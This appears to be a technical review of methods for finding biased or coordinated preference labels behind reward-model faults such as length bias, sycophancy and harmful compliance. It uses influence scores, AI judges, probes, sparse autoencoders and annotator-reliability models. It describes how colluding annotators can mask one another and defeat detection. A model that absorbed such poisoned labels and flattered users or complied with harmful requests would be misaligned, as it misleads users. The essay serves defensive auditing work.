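An auditor can look for length bias without a model by flagging every pair in which the longer answer won. This rule would catch all 984 planted labels, but it would also flag about 61% to 72% of the sound labels, depending on which published proportions one uses. Its AUROC would be between 0.64 and 0.70, and influence did better. A likely reason is that the weight 1 − σ(d) gives a larger score to a label that contradicts what the model learned from the other pairs.

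Retraining gave similar results. After the researchers flipped the 9.84% of labels that looked most harmful, the retrained model favoured shorter answers more often but was only slightly more accurate overall. Accuracy on the Concise set rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, while accuracy on the pairs where the longer answer had won fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Weighted by the sizes of the two sets, overall accuracy rose from 47% to 49%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

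The sycophancy results were better. Flipping 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic pairs and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on the more sycophantic ones. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. Some of the gain was to be expected, because the less sycophantic pairs were also used to choose which labels to flip.

A trusted set can be small if it resembles the training data. Accuracy stopped improving at about 50 trusted pairs for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. But when the researchers used 145 trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the AUROC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from ChatGPT users and range from single keywords to long instructions, and a newer model wrote the answers. Auditors should therefore draw trusted prompts from the same source as the training prompts where possible.

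### Labels that nobody altered

Planted errors are convenient for testing because the researchers know which labels they flipped. To test the method on unaltered data, Min and colleagues restored the original labels, trained new models and selected the 100 labels that appeared most harmful to performance on the Concise set. Four people, including two co-authors, chose the more helpful answer in each pair without seeing the original label. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 selected labels, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 of the top 100 and 33 of a random 100.

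The ranking therefore found labels that other people reject. It is less certain whether length or flattery caused those errors, because the checkers judged only which answer was more helpful. The random sample also included pairs in which the shorter answer had won. A random sample of only pairs in which the longer answer had won would show how much ranking by influence improves on simply comparing lengths.

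Removing harmful labels from real data has been less successful. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 human choices between two short summaries. They left out the source text to save computation. They scored each training pair against 100 randomly chosen validation pairs, removed the most harmful ones and retrained.

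The best result was a gain of 1.5 percentage points after removing 10% of the pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, this is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. At that level, removing pairs by influence worked better than removing them at random or by gradient similarity. But influence and gradient similarity largely agreed about which pairs were worst, so it is hard to see why only one of them helped. The validation pairs were a general sample, so this was a search for harmful labels of any kind, and it provides little evidence on whether a targeted trusted set would work.

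A model can also pick up a fault before it learns from any comparison. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four language models on unaltered Anthropic-HH data. The models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8. Most of the increase came from the first stage, in which the models learned to imitate the preferred answers. The researchers adapted influence scores to each stage. An auditor of a chatbot would need to do the same, because scoring only the comparisons would miss much of the cause.

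### Influence scores against AI judges

An auditor could also ask an AI model which answer is better and flag the labels that disagree. Min and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, giving each model three worked examples. At the same false positive rate, influence functions caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o did, and 25.6 points more than Gemini. For sycophancy-biased labels, the leads were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help.

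The judges had a harder task because they were asked only which answer was more helpful and honest. The influence method used a trusted set that targeted the bias, and for sycophancy the researchers had built that set from ratings by the same two AI models. A judge that rated each answer directly for sycophancy might have done much better.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), a newer comparison from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a fault that nobody had planted. During DPO, the language model OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,000 training pairs in three ways, including a gradient-based influence method and GPT-5-mini ratings of how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one.

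The last was a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations. The researchers computed it from prompts that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards, then looked for training pairs whose two answers differed in the same direction. Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, more than the judge or the gradient method did. Those two methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. The probe cost about $30 to run, the gradient method $320 and the judge $500.

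This is good evidence that attribution can find the causes of a fault that nobody planted deliberately, but AI models generated the data, so it doesn't test attribution on human labels. GPT-5-mini is also well behind the best judges of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with these stronger judges.

Using several reward models as judges may help identify biased labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, none of them based on influence. One method removed a pair when most of a committee of six reward models disagreed with its label. Models trained on the remaining pairs had the highest average reward on all four datasets tested, ahead of those trained on data cleaned by GPT-4o. However, the rewards came from another reward model, which may share the committee's biases. Public reward models often favour answers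 that agree with a user's mistake, so a committee of them could fail to remove the labels that a flattery audit is meant to find.

Other work suggests that success at finding planted faults is a poor guide to success at finding natural ones. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested AI judges, probes and gradient methods on examples used to train OLMo models as assistants. The methods worked when the researchers mixed in data known to cause misbehaviour, and the AI judge did best. On most behaviours that arose naturally, no method beat random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% that a method ranked highest did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often. The examples were single responses rather than preference pairs, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the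 AUROC of 0.80.

### Finding a bias that nobody has named

Min and colleagues knew which bias they were looking for before they chose the trusted pairs. An auditor without a specific bias in mind can start by checking which features of an answer predict that annotators will choose it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features of answers that influenced annotators' choices in seven datasets. They converted each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that described each difference using about four of 32 features. An AI model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated its effect on the annotators' choices, holding the difference in answer length constant.

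On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points. The features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the annotators' explanations matched at least one active feature, while 33% matched at least one randomly chosen inactive feature.

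These features are correlations, and a preference for headings isn't an error. The method also misses flattery because it embeds only the answers. Adding the prompt did not improve its predictions overall, but the prompt is needed to recognise when an answer agrees with a user's mistake.

A reward model may learn something different from what these features of the data describe. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of reward models with one and three billion parameters, which had been trained on about 102,000 preference pairs chosen for safety. They looked for features whose activity differed between preferred and rejected answers, and GPT-4o picked out those related to safety. They used the remaining 32 features to score how strongly each pair taught the model to be safe.

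Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing random pairs gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3. The gains are modest, but the feature-based method beat random removal at every removal level from 2% to 10%.

The opposite experiment had a larger effect. Flipping the labels on the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs, about 500, cut the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1 and hardly changed its score for ordinary chat. Flipping 0.5% at random did no harm, so the damage depended on which pairs were flipped.

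*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds sparse autoencoder features into the reward model itself, so an auditor can trace each score to a few of them.

Once the features suggest a bias, the auditor can build a trusted set for it and compute influence scores. Several biases are worth checking together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated biases at once, so correcting one can make a model rely more on another. For instance, correcting a model with a trusted set that favours short answers might leave it rewarding brief flattery.

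### Learning an annotator's priorities

Influence scores may also help explain how an annotator's priorities differ from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged answers by a weighted sum of human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gave the most weight to correctness and a negative weight to verbosity. Bob's weights differed across five versions of the test, and in one he valued complexity and verbosity almost three times as much as correctness. The two agreed on about 73% of labels.

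The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each label by how it affected the model's loss on Alice's labels. They split Bob's labels at the median score and fitted a linear classifier on the four ratings to separate the helpful half from the harmful half. They then used the classifier's weights as Bob's new priorities, which raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8 percentage points. The same procedure with distance-based scores lowered his agreement with her. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough for the method to work.

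The new weights describe what an annotator overvalues, which gives an auditor more useful feedback to pass on than a list of flagged pairs. But Alice and Bob were formulas that used identical ratings, and Bob's weights changed exactly as the correction specified. Real annotators may disagree about how correct an answer is as well as how much correctness matters, and each would probably see only a few examples.

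## From suspicious labels to suspicious annotators

After scoring every label, the auditor can group the scores by annotator to identify suspicious annotators. Grouping can strengthen weak evidence, since a detector's average score over hundreds of labels may be reliable even if most of the labels it flags are correct. But an annotator's average depends partly on which items they received, and an auditor who overlooks this may accuse careful people.

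### Adding up influence scores

The sum of the influence scores of an annotator's labels estimates the effect of deleting them all together. Dividing that sum by the number of labels gives the average effect per label. The sum and the mean can rank annotators very differently. An annotator with 5,000 labels can have a large sum from slightly biased work, while one with ten labels can have an extreme mean by chance.

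*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) appears to be the only study that has added up influence scores for real annotators and checked the totals by retraining. It used MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. For each pair, one of 380 crowdworkers was given a sentence and wrote another that agreed with it, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers summed the influence of each worker's examples on the test loss, then retrained the model without those examples, one worker at a time. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

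This was an easier case than a preference audit. The model was a logistic regression on averaged word vectors, which got only 50.4% of the three-way test questions right. The workers also wrote half of each example, so their influence reflects their writing as well as their labels. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a neural reward model and real preference annotators. Min and colleagues corrected annotators' priorities, but those annotators were simulated.

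The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The paper gives conflicting results for the most prolific worker, who wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the dataset. The main text reports that retraining without their examples made the model worse overall, but the appendix describes the worker as lowering performance on many genres. Workers who improved the model on fiction tended to harm it on travel writing and government documents, and vice versa. An auditor who reports that an annotator harmed a model should therefore say on which prompts.

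If several annotators label the same item and the model trains on their combined vote, the auditor must divide the item's influence among them. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this by splitting the training loss into one part per vote. If two of three annotators choose answer A and the other chooses B, the training label is two-thirds A and one-third B, and each vote's part of the loss has a weight of one third. The influence formula then gives each vote its own score.

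Zhang and colleagues used these scores to find wrong votes in 13 datasets. The best version had an average AUPRC of 0.88 when majority voting combined the votes, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative. Its average was 0.70 when majority voting was replaced by the Dawid–Skene model, the classic method for estimating annotators' error rates. The test therefore combined influence scores with crowdsourcing statistics, but the voters were short labelling programs and simple classifiers, whose errors may differ from people's.

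### Sharing credit by Shapley value

Removing one annotator at a time can give misleading results when annotators duplicate each other's work. For example, two annotators might each raise accuracy by 10 points alone, but by no more than that together. Removing either one then changes nothing, so both appear useless. The Shapley value averages an annotator's contribution over every order in which the annotators could have joined the project, which gives each of these two 5 points.

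An exact calculation needs a training run for every possible group of annotators, and 500 annotators form 2⁵⁰⁰ groups. *WeShap* (Guan and Koudas, 2024) avoids this by replacing the real system with a simpler one, in which majority voting combines the labels and a nearest-neighbour classifier learns from them. Exact values for that system can be computed in time that grows with the square of the number of label sources. The tests also used labelling programs. Revising the set of programs based on these values improved the final model's accuracy by 5.0 points on average over earlier methods, even though the final model was often not a nearest-neighbour classifier.

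The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit or blame, but an auditor deciding whose labels to delete needs to know the effect of deleting them from the actual dataset. Retraining without an annotator's labels measures that effect directly.

### Annotators who receive harder items

Suppose two equally careful annotators each mislabel 3% of easy pairs and 15% of hard ones. If 80% of the first annotator's pairs are hard and only 20% of the second's are, the first will get 12.6% of labels wrong and the second 5.4%. Statisticians call this confounding by assignment. It can make the best annotators look worst, because a sensible manager gives them the hardest work. Influence scores have the same problem even when every label is right, since unusual inputs tend to have large scores.

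Features of both the annotator and the item help to predict errors. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) studied 42,611 expert-checked ratings of search results by 751 annotators. Their model predicted which ratings were wrong with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75. It relied on the annotator's recent error rate and experience, and on features of the search, such as its popularity and the country it came from.

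One remedy is a regression that separates these influences:

score = item-type effect + date effect + annotator effect + remainder

The date effect stops the auditor from blaming annotators for a change in the guidelines. A common version of the model treats the annotator effects as random draws from a population, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. If differences between annotators account for 5% of the variation in scores, the estimate for an annotator with n labels keeps n/(n + 19) of their measured gap from the average, which is 34% with 10 labels and 84% with 100. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba et al., 2024) uses random-effects models to rate the credibility of crowd workers who checked whether faces matched.

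A regression can adjust only for recorded variables. It also needs different annotators to answer the same kinds of questions. If one person answers all the legal questions in Welsh, no calculation can separate that person's effect from the topic's.

Random assignment solves this for future work, because every annotator then receives the same mix of items on average. Repeated items are better still, because annotators who label the same pair face the same difficulty, which cancels out when they are compared. A company can do this by putting the same 50 pairs, unmarked, into every annotator's queue.

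With repeated items, the auditor can also test for differences between annotators without assuming anything about how scores vary. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the annotators' names 5,000 times among the responses to each item. Annotators' writing styles differed much more in the real data than in the shuffled data, so the items could not explain the differences. The same test would work on suspicion scores.

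If the annotators labelled no pairs in common in the original data, the auditor can give the suspects and a comparison group the same new batch of pairs. This measures how they label now, which may differ from how they labelled before the audit began.

| Method | What it estimates | Annotators with few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | Effect of deleting all their labels | Usually close to zero |
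| Mean influence score | Effect of a typical label | Very noisy, so they fill both ends of the ranking |
| Annotator effect from a random-effects regression | Effect of a typical label, allowing for item type and date | Pulled towards the average |
| Retraining without the annotator | Actual effect of deletion | Often too small to distinguish from variation between training runs |
| Shapley value | Average effect of joining the other annotators | Usually close to zero |

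### False accusations among 500 annotators

As before, take bad labels to score 1.19 standard deviations higher than good ones on average, which corresponds to the AUROC of 0.80 in the length-bias test. Suppose 5% of a typical annotator's labels are bad but 30% of one annotator's are. That person's mean score will be higher by

(0.30 − 0.05) × 1.19 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

The mean of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.10, so after 100 labels the annotator stands out by about 3 standard errors.

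An honest annotator has a 0.13% chance of exceeding a threshold of 3 standard errors. Among 500 honest annotators, that gives about 0.7 false accusations. The same threshold catches the bad annotator only about half the time, because their expected score is almost exactly at the threshold.

This calculation assumes that each annotator's scores vary independently, which they will not if some annotators specialise in hard topics or have consistent tastes. With a correlation of just 0.05 between scores from the same annotator, the variance of the mean is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as large and the standard error rises to 0.24. The bad annotator now stands out by only about 1.2 standard errors. An auditor who kept the old threshold would accuse about 55 of the 500 honest annotators.

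Collecting more labels from each person barely helps. The standard error cannot fall below √0.05 ≈ 0.22, so the signal never exceeds 1.3 standard errors. Comparing annotators on the same pairs removes the part of the correlation that comes from assignment but not the part that comes from taste, and the auditor must then decide whether the taste is an error.

The figure of 0.05 is an assumption, but an auditor can estimate the real one from the data. If the mean scores of annotators with 100 labels each have a spread of 0.24 standard deviations, and independent scores would give 0.10, the auditor should use 0.24 to judge any one annotator's mean.

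At the lower AUROC of 0.71 that Min and colleagues found for sycophancy, the same annotator would stand out by only 2 standard errors after 100 labels and would need about 230 labels to reach 3 standard errors, even if the scores were independent. Many annotators supply far fewer. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists five language datasets with more than 50 annotators each, and in three of them the average annotator labelled 60 examples or fewer.

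### Judging annotators from labels alone

The Dawid–Skene model, from the 1970s, estimates each annotator's reliability without a trained model or any checked labels. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix of the probability of each response for each true label. For example, an annotator might choose the first answer 90% of the time when it is better and 20% of the time when it is worse. The matrix can therefore show whether an annotator favours one position, as well as whether they are generally careless.

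The true labels are unknown, so the model estimates them and the confusion matrices in turn, a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM). It usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting each annotator's errors. It then recalculates the probability of every possible true label. In the form that Ibrahim and colleagues give,

P(true label is k) ∝ P(k) × product over annotators of P(their response | k)

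where P(k) is the overall frequency of label k. These probabilities give new error rates, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stop changing.

Say Ann, Bo and Cy each label the same 20 pairs. They all agree on 12, while Cy disagrees with the other two on 5, Bo on 2 and Ann on 1. Judged by majority vote, their accuracies are 0.95 for Ann, 0.90 for Bo and 0.75 for Cy. For simplicity, give each person a single accuracy and assume that either answer is equally likely to be better. On the pair where Ann stands alone, the odds that she is right are

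(0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90) × (0.25/0.75) = 0.70

which is a probability of 0.41. Ann therefore gets partial credit for that pair, while Bo and Cy lose some. The probability rises to 0.49 in the next round and 0.53 in the one after, and it settles at 0.79. The final accuracies are 0.98, 0.86 and 0.71. The model has come to believe Ann over her two colleagues, which a majority vote could never do.

All this assumes that the annotators err independently. If Bo and Cy often made the same mistakes for the same reason, their agreement would look like confirmation and Ann would look unreliable.

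The model also needs many labels from each annotator. CommitmentBank, one of the datasets Deng and colleagues list, has seven possible labels, so each annotator's confusion matrix has 42 free entries, but the average annotator supplied 24 labels.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, apply the same idea to preferences. They give each answer a score r and each annotator a competence β, and set

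P(annotator prefers answer 1) = σ( β (r₁ − r₂) )

A β of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 someone who clicks at random, and −1 an adversary who tends to pick the worse answer. EM again alternates between estimating the annotators' β values and the answers' scores. If the better answer always scores one point higher, an annotator who picks it seven times in ten gets a β of 0.85, and one who picks it three times in ten gets −0.85. The method outperformed earlier ones in the paper's experiments, especially when there were many spammers.

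Changing the sign of every β and every r leaves the formula's probabilities the same. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether most annotators are honest or most are adversaries, and must either assume that most are honest or check some answers.

The method also needs answers that appear in several comparisons. If each answer appears only once, the auditor could use the reward model's scores as r, but a model that scores flattery highly would make annotators who like flattery look competent.

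### When reliability and influence disagree

Dawid–Skene measures how often annotators are wrong, while influence measures how their labels affected the model. An annotator might label 1,000 pairs carefully, except for 40 in which the user states a mistaken belief and the annotator always picks the flattering answer. An accuracy of 96% would put this person near the top of a Dawid–Skene ranking, yet those 40 labels could be a major cause of the model's flattery. Dawid–Skene would rank someone who clicks at random near the bottom, but that person's total influence on flattery may be close to zero because some of the random labels favour it and others oppose it.

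Researchers have seen such disagreements with labelling programs. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* examined 28 programs that judged whether a sentence describes a chemical causing a disease. Programs that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate programs did not. This is partly because each program could give only one of the two labels, so removing one that labelled many sentences changed the balance between the classes. Guan and Koudas give an example of three programs, one of which is right only about half the time, which is chance level for two classes. Removing it still badly damages the classifier, because its labels cover the region near the class boundary, where the other two provide little information.

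The methods also disagree when most annotators share a bias. If most prefer flattery, Dawid–Skene will treat the flattering answers as correct and rate the annotators who chose accurate answers as less reliable. Measuring influence on a trusted set labelled by outsiders does not have this problem.

Reliability and influence are therefore both worth computing, although neither shows intent. An annotator with low reliability and little influence may need retraining or replacement but does not explain the fault. If an annotator is reliable overall but has a harmful influence, the auditor should look for a particular topic or instruction behind it.

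### Errors and legitimate disagreement

Both methods can also single out a careful annotator who holds a minority view or knows more than the others. *GPM* (2020), a statistical model of annotators' behaviour, calls these annotators' answers "divergent" and treats them separately from unreliable ones.

Annotators differ in stable ways. Chen and colleagues studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each choice. The researchers trained a classifier to tell which of the four had given a response, after removing as much of the item's content as they could. It was right 57.3% of the time from one response and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of this accuracy may come from how people write their explanations, so the labels alone would probably be less distinctive.

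Deng and colleagues found that models predicted individual labels better on six of eight datasets when they learned a separate representation of each annotator. This suggests that some disagreement is more than random error, but it isn't necessarily thoughtful, since an annotator who clicks the same answer every time is also easy to predict.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether standard filters can separate spammers from dissenters. It used ratings of harmful language from 123 people and survey answers from 207 crowdworkers. Other quality checks had already identified 19 of the raters and 40 of the crowdworkers as spammers. Everyone had answered every item, so the differences between annotators could not be due to their being given different items.

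The filters often removed genuine annotators who disagreed with the majority. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, even though 15% to 19% were spammers. When they removed more, every filter moved the average label further from the average among genuine annotators. On the survey data, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Most spammers looked statistically normal, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A spammer who always gives the most common answer can agree with other people more often than a thoughtful dissenter.

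Asking annotators to label some pairs twice separates carelessness from dissent more directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend this check for preference data because comparison with an expert can penalise an honest difference in taste. They model an annotator who considers some pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If careful judgements never change, someone who is careful 80% of the time will repeat their choice on 82% of pairs, while someone who always guesses will do so on 50%. Holding a minority view does not lower this figure, but the check also misses deliberate, consistent bias.

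The case for keeping dissenting labels is strongest when a model will serve people who want different things. Deleting those labels makes the data look more unanimous than the population is. It may also worsen an existing imbalance, since *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models designed to predict individual opinions do better for annotators who agree with others. Having more labels from an annotator was not significantly associated with better predictions. The dissenter may also be right, like a doctor who rejects a reassuring but dangerous answer that the other annotators prefer.

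One argument for a single standard is that an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who will read it. If half the annotators reward warmth and half reward bluntness, that score will be a compromise that may suit neither group. A company also needs to be able to say what it trained the model to do, which is difficult if each annotator applied their own rule. Annotators who agreed to follow a guideline but followed their own taste made errors by that guideline, even if they were sincere.

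Which argument is stronger depends on whether the guideline or the facts determine which answer is better. If a user gets a date wrong and one answer accepts the mistake, a label favouring that answer is an error, and the auditor can correct it without accusing anyone of misconduct. If both answers are accurate and one is warmer, the label records a preference and there is good reason to keep it. For cases in between, the auditor can ask the annotator to explain a dozen of the disputed choices, without saying which answer the majority preferred. An annotator who is an expert can often point to a fact the others missed.

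## Why labels that agree hide from one-at-a-time scores

Scoring labels or annotators one at a time works badly when several annotators supply the same wrong label. Suppose 20 annotators label the same item and the model predicts the mean of their labels. Twelve honest annotators answer 0 and eight coordinated ones answer 1, so the prediction is 0.40. Removing one coordinated label lowers the prediction to 7/19, or 0.368, a change of 0.032. Removing all eight lowers it to 0, a change of 0.40. Removing eight times as many labels therefore has nearly 13 times the effect.

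The 0.032 is the exact leave-one-out effect, so a more accurate estimator would not help. It is small because seven matching labels remain.

| Coordinated labels out of 20 | Effect of removing one of them | Sum of those effects | Effect of removing them all | Effect of removing one honest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
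| 12 | 0.021 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.011 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.042 |

The sum of the individual effects is the same for 8 coordinated labels as for 12 and lower for 16, so it is most misleading when the group does the most damage.

With 12 coordinated labels, the prediction is 0.60. The honest labels are 0.6 away from it and the coordinated ones 0.4, so any method that flags outliers, such as training loss or self-influence, will flag the honest annotators. Influence on a trusted set still has the right sign, because removing a coordinated label of 1 always lowers the prediction. But each coordinated label's score shrinks as the group grows and may fall below the auditor's threshold.

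### Leverage

An example's leverage, h, is how much the model's prediction for that example would rise if its label rose by one. Each of the 20 labels has a leverage of 1/20. In linear regression, leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for examples that few others resemble. If an example is far enough from all the others, the fitted line passes almost through it whatever its label is.

The basic influence formula ignores leverage. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in linear regression, the true effect of removing one example is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. For a coordinated label in the group of eight, the estimate is 0.6/20 = 0.030 and the leverage is 0.05, so the true effect is 0.030/0.95, or about 0.032. With a leverage of 0.5, the estimate would be half the true effect.

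One-at-a-time scores can rank the wrong example as most influential. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, fitted a line to 1,000 points with a downward trend and one point a million units away along both axes. That point changed the slope from about −1 to about +1. The influence formula still ranked an ordinary point as more influential, because the line passed so close to the distant point that its error was almost zero.

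Hu and colleagues also give an exact result for c identical examples, each with leverage h:

effect of removing all c / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Together, c copies of an example act like one example with c times the weight, and therefore c times the leverage. If each copy has leverage h, removing them all has an effect proportional to c/(1 − ch), while removing one has an effect proportional to 1/(1 − h). For the eight coordinated labels, the ratio of the two effects is 8 × 0.95/0.6 = 12.7, which matches 0.40/0.032 apart from rounding.

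The ratio can be far larger. With h = 0.09 and c = 10, it is 10 × 0.91/0.1 = 91. An auditor who tested one of these labels and multiplied its effect by ten would miss 89% of the combined effect. With h = 0.001, the ratio for ten copies is only 10.1, so adding up the individual effects works well. Ten colluding annotators are therefore hardest to detect from individual scores when they label an unusual kind of prompt that almost nobody else has labelled.

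*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as language models become more capable, texts with the same meaning produce the same gradients in training. Colluders who label differently worded versions of one question could therefore have much the same effect as those who label the same question repeatedly.

### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when bad examples that agree hide one another's effects, as the eight coordinated labels do. Swamping occurs when bad examples shift the model so far that sound ones look bad, as happens to the eight honest annotators when 12 others coordinate. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes masking as a problem of false negatives and swamping as one of false positives.

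Hu and colleagues name two ways a group effect can differ from the sum of the individual effects. In amplification, the group effect is much larger than the sum, as with the coordinated labels. In cancellation, removing the whole group has less effect than removing only part of it.

A small regression shows how cancellation happens. Fit a line to five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, 0, 0, 0 and −6. The line predicts −1 at x = 0. Removing the label −6 raises that prediction by 1.10, and removing the label 1 raises it by 0.40, so both labels seem to be lowering it. Removing both raises it by only 1.00. The −6 tilts the line so steeply that the label 1 lies below it. Without the −6, the label 1 lies above the line, and removing it lowers the prediction. An auditor who removed the two labels whose individual removal raised the prediction most would have discarded the label 1,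 which looked harmful only because of the −6.

Amplification and cancellation both depend on cross-leverage, which is how much the prediction for one example moves when another example's label changes. If every cross-leverage is zero, the exact individual effects add up to the group effect. Hu and colleagues prove that with even one non-zero value, choosing the examples with the largest individual effects can give the wrong group.

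An auditor who already suspects a particular group can estimate its effect more accurately with the Newton step, which recomputes the curvature of the loss without that group (*Rescaled Influence Functions*, 2025). The eight coordinated labels exert a total pull of 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 on the prediction. The ordinary formula divides this by all 20 labels and gives 0.24, while the Newton step divides it by the 12 labels that remain and gives the correct 0.40. However, the paper notes that each new group requires another matrix inversion. The auditor can't try every possible group, and so needs a way to find likely ones.

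### Removing the worst label and recomputing

An auditor can score every label, remove the most harmful one, refit the model, and repeat. In the 20-label example, if the auditor knows that the prediction is too high, the eight removals lower it by 0.032, 0.035, 0.039, 0.044, 0.050, 0.057, 0.066 and 0.077. These add up to the full 0.40. The effects grow because each removal leaves fewer matching labels.

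The auditor has to know the right direction. Suppose 12 of 20 annotators coordinate and the auditor repeatedly removes whichever label is furthest from the prediction. The first label removed is an honest 0, which raises the prediction from 0.60 to 0.63 and puts it even further from the other honest labels. The procedure would remove all eight honest labels and leave only the coordinated ones, which are wrong.

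Huang and colleagues tested repeated removal by asking whether deleting up to 1% of a dataset could reverse the sign of a regression slope. In one simulation, 1,000 points have a slope of −0.99, but ten distant points bring the slope of the whole dataset to 0.52. Ranking points by their individual effects, even when those effects were calculated exactly, selected a mixture of ordinary and distant points, and deleting them left the slope positive. Repeated removal selected exactly the ten distant points.

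The same thing happened with real data. In a gene-expression dataset of 65,539 points, repeated removal found 172 whose deletion changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. The one-pass methods failed to reverse the slope even when they could delete 656 points. In a sample of 340 houses, repeated removal found three whose deletion reversed the relationship between pool size and price, and the one-pass methods again failed.

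Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which repeated removal with exact effects failed, but it did fail on some datasets that researchers had built to defeat it. This is less reassuring for an audit than for ordinary statistics, because colluding annotators could also choose their labels to defeat the method.

In the five-point regression, recomputing after removing the −6 shows that the label 1 should stay. Hu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best pair in cases of cancellation like this one if the pair includes the most influential single example. Otherwise, the method removes the wrong example first and cannot restore it later.

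Amplification can cause this mistake. Suppose two identical labels each have an effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.4, so removing both has an effect of 6. Another two identical labels each have an effect of 1.5 but a leverage of only 0.1, so removing both has an effect of about 3.4. An auditor who can remove only two labels, and who chooses by individual effect, would start with one from the second pair and could then no longer remove both labels in the first.

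Repeated removal also gets stuck if nothing changes until several labels are removed. Suppose a classifier copies the majority label among the five nearest training examples, and all five are wrong but the next nearest are right. Removing one or two wrong labels changes nothing, but removing a third corrects the answer. In *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar limit for choosing training data. If groups of examples need different, unknown numbers of members before they have any effect, no selection method can guarantee a result within a fixed fraction of the best, even if it recomputes after every choice.

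For real models, the main obstacle to repeated removal is computation. On a regression with 75,000 points and 50 variables, Huang and colleagues needed about 75 seconds for repeated removal and 0.05 seconds for a single pass. A neural network needs retraining at each step, and Hu and colleagues did five times that work because they averaged over five trained networks to reduce the effect of chance. In their tests on regression, logistic regression and a small digit classifier, repeated removal found groups with more influence than a single pass did at every group size they tried. Removing labels in batches would save training runs, but labels within a batch could still mask one another.

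### Deleting random groups

Another approach is to compare each example with many random subsets of the data, in the hope that some contain few bad examples. Zhao and colleagues developed a version for linear regression with many variables:

1. For each example, draw many random subsets of the others, each about half the size of the dataset.
2. Measure how much adding the example changes the relationship between the variables and the outcome in each subset.
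3. Record the largest and smallest changes.
4. Use both to assemble a subset that is probably clean, then test every other example against it.

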